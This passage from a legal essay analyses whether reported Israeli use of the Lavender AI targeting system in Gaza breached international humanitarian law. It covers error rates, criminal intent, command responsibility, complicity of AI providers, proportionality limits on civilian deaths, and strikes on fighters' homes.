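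To work out how many strikes were unlawful, an investigator would first need to know whom on the list the army attacked. Suppose it attacked 100 of them, with the same error rate. About ten would be civilians whom the software had wrongly marked. The investigator would then need to know what checks were feasible. If an analyst could have caught eight of the errors by spending an hour on each file, and the army had the analysts and the time, those eight strikes would have breached the duty to verify. The other two may have been lawful mistakes. An hour might not have been feasible if the men would have escaped or launched an attack within minutes, but that is harder to argue for junior members whom the army waited to bomb at home.

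Criminal guilt would also depend on what each commander knew about the error rate. If each identification has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 identifications are correct is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A commander who knew the rate and approved all 100 strikes would have been practically certain that some would hit civilians, but could still say of any single strike that the target was probably a fighter.

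A prosecutor would stress the first fact and argue that civilian deaths were bound to occur "in the ordinary course of events". The defence would answer that the commander directed every attack at a presumed fighter and would gladly have avoided the errors. I think the text of the ICC's statute favours the defence if the court examines each attack separately, because the crime requires an attack directed at civilians. The prosecutor would have a much stronger case under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, since a known error rate of one in ten is good evidence that the commander saw the risk. A junior officer who didn't know about the 10% error rate would have a stronger defence than the person who read the sample results and approved the list.

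### Whether AI creates the gap

People made mistakes of this kind, and escaped punishment for them, long before Lavender. *Mistakes in War (2024)*, by Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School and the journalist Azmat Khan, describes the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime and called the bombing a "tragic accident".

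The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that if a soldier who mistakenly kills civilians commits no crime, there is nothing new about a machine's error not being a crime either, and this gap should worry us only if machines make it larger. Marta Bo disputes this in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps (2025)*. Their exchange is about autonomous weapons, but Lavender leaves the decision with an officer, so prosecutors would at least know whose state of mind to examine.

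Heller is right that the gap already exists, but Lavender could still widen it by spreading knowledge among many people. According to the sources, someone on the development team knew that the training data included civil defence workers. Intelligence staff knew the result of the sample, and the officers approving targets knew how little they were checking. Any of them might honestly have believed that someone else was catching the errors. A single officer who had built the case against a target would find that harder to claim.

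The law professor Michael Scharf and his co-author Bazzy use Gaza as the case study in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026). They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault, and want judges to extend command responsibility instead. That doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is a low threshold, but the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and an honest mistake is not a crime. Scharf and Bazzy would therefore treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". But software has no intent or knowledge, so judges would have to decide what counts as a crime by a program, and defendants could object that the court had invented the offence after the fact.

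People who help others commit crimes are another group of possible defendants, as the word "facilitation" in Milanovic's title suggests. Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* examines aiding and abetting alongside command responsibility, and *Contemporary accomplices?* (Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the ICC's statute. The court can try only individuals, not companies. It also requires someone who aids or abets a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, so an executive who sold a system for profit, knowing that the buyer might misuse it, could well escape conviction. And if the buyer's officers made honest mistakes, there may be no crime that the executive could have assisted.

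## Strikes on homes and preset limits on civilian deaths

Even if every man Lavender marked had been a fighter, the relatives and neighbours in the house with him would still be civilians, and an army that bombs the house at night knows it will probably kill some of them. Whether the strike is lawful then depends on proportionality, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the military gain, and on the duty to choose weapons and methods that limit that harm.

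### Who set the limits

A New York Times investigation is another source for the limits, besides the +972 Magazine officers. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported that military leaders issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. The reporters reviewed dozens of military records, interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and verified the orders with officers who knew their content, so the figure of 20 has better support than the other numbers reported for Lavender. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

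Israeli protocols had four risk levels, which allowed no civilian deaths or up to five, ten or 20. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths and only rarely ten or more. None of the levels was 15, so the officers who gave +972 Magazine that number may have misremembered, or their unit may have had its own rule. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to put more than ten civilians at risk if the target was a junior fighter who posed no immediate danger to Israeli ground troops.

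Commanders set these limits, which would raise the same legal question if officers had compiled the target list by hand. Michael Schmitt, also a professor at Reading, says in his June 2024 article for the Lieber Institute that neither Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm. Planners judge proportionality later. AI matters here mainly because it lengthened the target list, which increased the number of houses to which officers could apply the limits.

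### What the test compares

A limit on deaths alone omits part of the expected civilian harm, which also includes injuries and damage to homes. Dahl (2025), in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict Under Customary International Law*, describes these losses as foreseeable but not intended. The military advantage has to be concrete and direct, so a vague hope that the attack will help win the war is not enough.

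The word "excessive" is hard to apply. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that the test balances things of different kinds and that IHL has no objective standard for the result. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) concludes that the judgment lies entirely with whoever interprets the rule. That goes too far, since hardly any lawyer would defend killing 100 civilians to destroy one rifle, but it fairly describes cases that are not clear either way.

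Two strikes could each be likely to kill 15 civilians but offer very different military advantages. In the first, the target is a battalion commander directing an attack from his flat, and killing him would probably disrupt it. In the second, the target is a recent recruit guarding a storeroom, who could be replaced the next day. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about the strike on the commander, but the strike on the guard is very hard to justify. A limit of 15 allows both strikes, while a limit of ten blocks both unless someone more senior approves them. No single limit is right for both, because it caps civilian deaths without regard to military advantage. That advantage doesn't depend on rank alone, since the guard would be a more valuable target if he were about to fire a rocket, and the commander a less valuable one if he had lost contact with his troops.

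The advantage also depends on the chance of success. If officers last located the guard several hours ago and there is only an even chance he is still at home, the expected advantage falls by half, but his relatives are probably still there. In mid-November 2023, according to Kingsley, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers last checked his location. The man had already left, and the strike killed two women.

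### What the attacker expected

A court would judge the commander on the information available before the strike, but it would not have to accept a careless estimate of civilian deaths. In the *Galić* case (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. The quality of the army's estimates therefore matters as much as the preset limit.

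For many strikes, the officers relied on a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers usually assumed that the people in a building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. The model depended on working phone networks and did not account for the fact that people tend to crowd together in a war.

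A strike on the Malaka family's house in Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how inaccurate an estimate of the number of people in a home could be. Sixteen people lived there before the war, and 52 were sheltering there that day. If the model had shown that 90% of the area's residents had left (an assumed figure), an officer would have expected to find fewer than two people inside. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel, and the strike could easily look proportionate to that aim if the estimate was two deaths.

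A commander with no reason to doubt the estimate might therefore have complied with the proportionality rule, but one who knew about the model's flaws would be harder to defend. Senior US officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. After strikes, the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so its officers had little chance to learn how accurate the model was.

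### A ceiling or a standing permission

Lawyers who disagree about the limits often have different procedures in mind. Armed forces commonly use the number of expected civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike, and a limit used this way is lawful. If 20 was such a limit, an officer expecting 25 deaths had to ask a superior, and an officer expecting 18 still had to consider whether the particular target justified them. If 20 was a standing permission, the officer expecting 18 deaths only had to check that the number was below 20, and nobody made the legally required judgment about whether the target justified those deaths.

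The reported order gave officers "authority", which could mean either. Schmitt's account of normal targeting supports the first reading, because he describes a planning cell, which may include legal advisers, checking each attack for proportionality. +972 Magazine's sources described something closer to the second. Kingsley also reports that officers needed senior approval only for targets too close to a sensitive site, such as a school, and that senior commanders regularly gave it.

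Another order, from 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials called this a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Schmitt told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might take it as a quota they had to reach. The leadership removed the cap two days later, leaving officers free to approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

Schmitt's Lieber Institute article discusses the two systems "in the abstract" and does not analyse the limits of 15 or 20 or the practice of waiting for targets to come home, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a defence of the limits. Schmitt makes a narrower argument about proportionality, that more detailed intelligence, for instance about which part of a building fighters are using, can help planners choose a weapon that spares the rest. This benefit depends on how commanders use the intelligence,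 and two senior Israeli officials told the Times that the air force had used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers when a smaller munition could have killed the target.

Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, responded to the Lavender investigation in a social media post quoted in The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza*. He wrote that, if the report was true, many Israeli strikes "would constitute the war crimes of launching disproportionate attacks". A permissive limit alone would not prove this, since an officer who expected one death under a limit of 20 may have done nothing wrong. Prosecutors would need to find strikes in which the attacker expected many deaths for a small gain and went ahead. At the ICC, they would also have to show that the expected harm was "clearly excessive". Saul's claim about "many" strikes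 is plausible if officers often used the full limit for junior fighters.

Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer are more cautious in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024). They think breaches of proportionality or of the duty to take precautions "seem likely" on the reported facts, but decline to judge any particular attack without confirmed information from inside the IDF. Similarly, Trumbull (2026) argues more generally in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack kills civilians.

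### How much a junior fighter counts

The proportionality rule compares the expected civilian harm with what a particular attack would achieve. An army can argue that every fighter Hamas lost weakened it as an organisation, and Israel's leaders believed after 7 October that the country faced an existential threat. But Schmitt puts Hamas's armed wing at 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began, so killing one ordinary member would reduce it by about 0.003%. Killing 3,000 members, a tenth of the lower figure, would also kill 60,000 civilians if every strike killed one fighter and 20 civilians, the full limit. This illustrates what the limit would permit and is not an estimate of what happened.

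The army's changes also weaken the case for a general limit of 20. Within a month, while the war continued, it had halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. That suggests commanders could distinguish these men from more urgent targets. The reduction does not prove they thought the earlier limit unlawful, because they were also running short of munitions and facing an international outcry.

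The dispute over strikes on commanders involves much larger numbers of civilian deaths. In late October 2023 an Israeli strike in Jabalia killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and, by Airwars' estimate, at least 125 other people. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, took the strike as a sign that the IDF tolerated several times as many civilian casualties as the US had in its war against ISIS. The comparison is evidence of what another military considered acceptable, but US policy does not define what is legally excessive.

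### Waiting for the target to come home

According to +972 Magazine, the army bombed junior fighters at home because they were easier to find there. One intelligence officer said the army bombed homes "as a first option", not because attacks elsewhere had failed.

Wiese and Langer argue that if Hamas fighters do not have the legal status of combatants, an attacker may target them only while they are actively taking part in hostilities, which a man asleep at home is not doing. On that view, bombing him there would be unlawful even if he lived alone. Many lawyers disagree. Schmitt lists members of organised armed groups among those an army may attack, in addition to people taking a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in guidance from 2009, also accepts that members with a continuous combat function can be targeted between operations.

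If the man is a lawful target at home, the next issue is whether the army could have attacked him somewhere safer for civilians. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose the target least dangerous to civilians when several military objectives offer a similar advantage. This rule fits awkwardly, because the man is the same target wherever he is attacked. The general duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm fits better, because the time and place of an attack are part of the method.

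The duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible. The IDF told the Times that Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians limited the precautions its forces could take. If a fighter spent his days underground, his home may have been the only place the army could find him. But if officers could have hit a junior member on an empty road the next morning with a similar chance of success, bombing his family's house would breach the duty, even if the expected civilian deaths were proportionate. To decide a real case, a court would need to know what surveillance the army had and what it expected to lose by waiting.

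Precautions can allow the target to escape. In 2014, the Israeli military tried to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, by bombing a house. It first telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, it attacked without warning while he was visiting his siblings' home, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The law does not require a warning that would defeat the purpose of the attack. Investigators could still ask whether the military needed a one-ton bomb, which the Times believes it used, and whether it could have attacked him before or after the visit.

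### Daniele's objection to weighing at all

Luigi Daniele, now an associate professor at the University of Molise in Italy, disputes the assumption underlying the other arguments. He made this criticism in "A Lethal Misconception in Gaza and Beyond", which EJIL:Talk! published in November 2023, months before the Lavender report. Milanovic helps edit the blog, but that does not mean he agrees with Daniele's argument.

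Proportionality applies only to "incidental" civilian harm. Daniele (2026), in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I*, reads the word narrowly and rejects as untenable the idea that it covers any "fortuitous" killing of civilians, no matter how many. Opinio Juris' *What We Are Really Arguing About* (2026), a reply to Daniele, takes his premise to be that harm to civilians must be a secondary effect of hitting the military target. Otherwise the attack is indiscriminate, and no military advantage can justify it. On this reading, bombing a house in Gaza could be unlawful if the same blast kills a fighter and 20 relatives, whatever his rank, and a lower limit on civilian deaths would not solve the problem.

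According to the reply, the premise would also outlaw ordinary attacks, such as firing a tank round at an enemy position when one civilian is standing within its lethal radius. This is a strong objection to the broad version of the argument, because the treaty plainly allows some foreseeable civilian deaths. A narrower version might apply only to attacks whose main foreseeable result is killing civilians, which would cover the strike on the house but perhaps not the tank round. But it is hard to decide when civilian deaths become the main result without bringing back some of the weighing Daniele wants to exclude.

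### Many strikes under one limit

Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That count does not show what officers expected before each strike or whom they were trying to kill. The Cipher Brief's *‘Rules of War’ are Complicated, not only in Gaza* argues that cumulative totals prove very little about individual attacks, but accepts that a pattern in how an army attacks can support an inference of wider violations. A written limit on civilian deaths is better evidence of such a pattern than a death toll, because it shows what commanders were willing to accept before the strikes. JURIST warns that a series of strikes the attacker calls proportionate could conceal a broader attack on civilians.

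The Cipher Brief notes that high totals may also suggest that a campaign has gone beyond what self-defence allows. In his November 2023 post, quoted in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, Milanovic concluded that so much was uncertain that the law on resorting to force, which includes self-defence, was "of little practical use" for the war in Gaza. A search found nothing by him on how many civilian deaths killing a junior fighter could justify, or on waiting to attack a man until he is at home.
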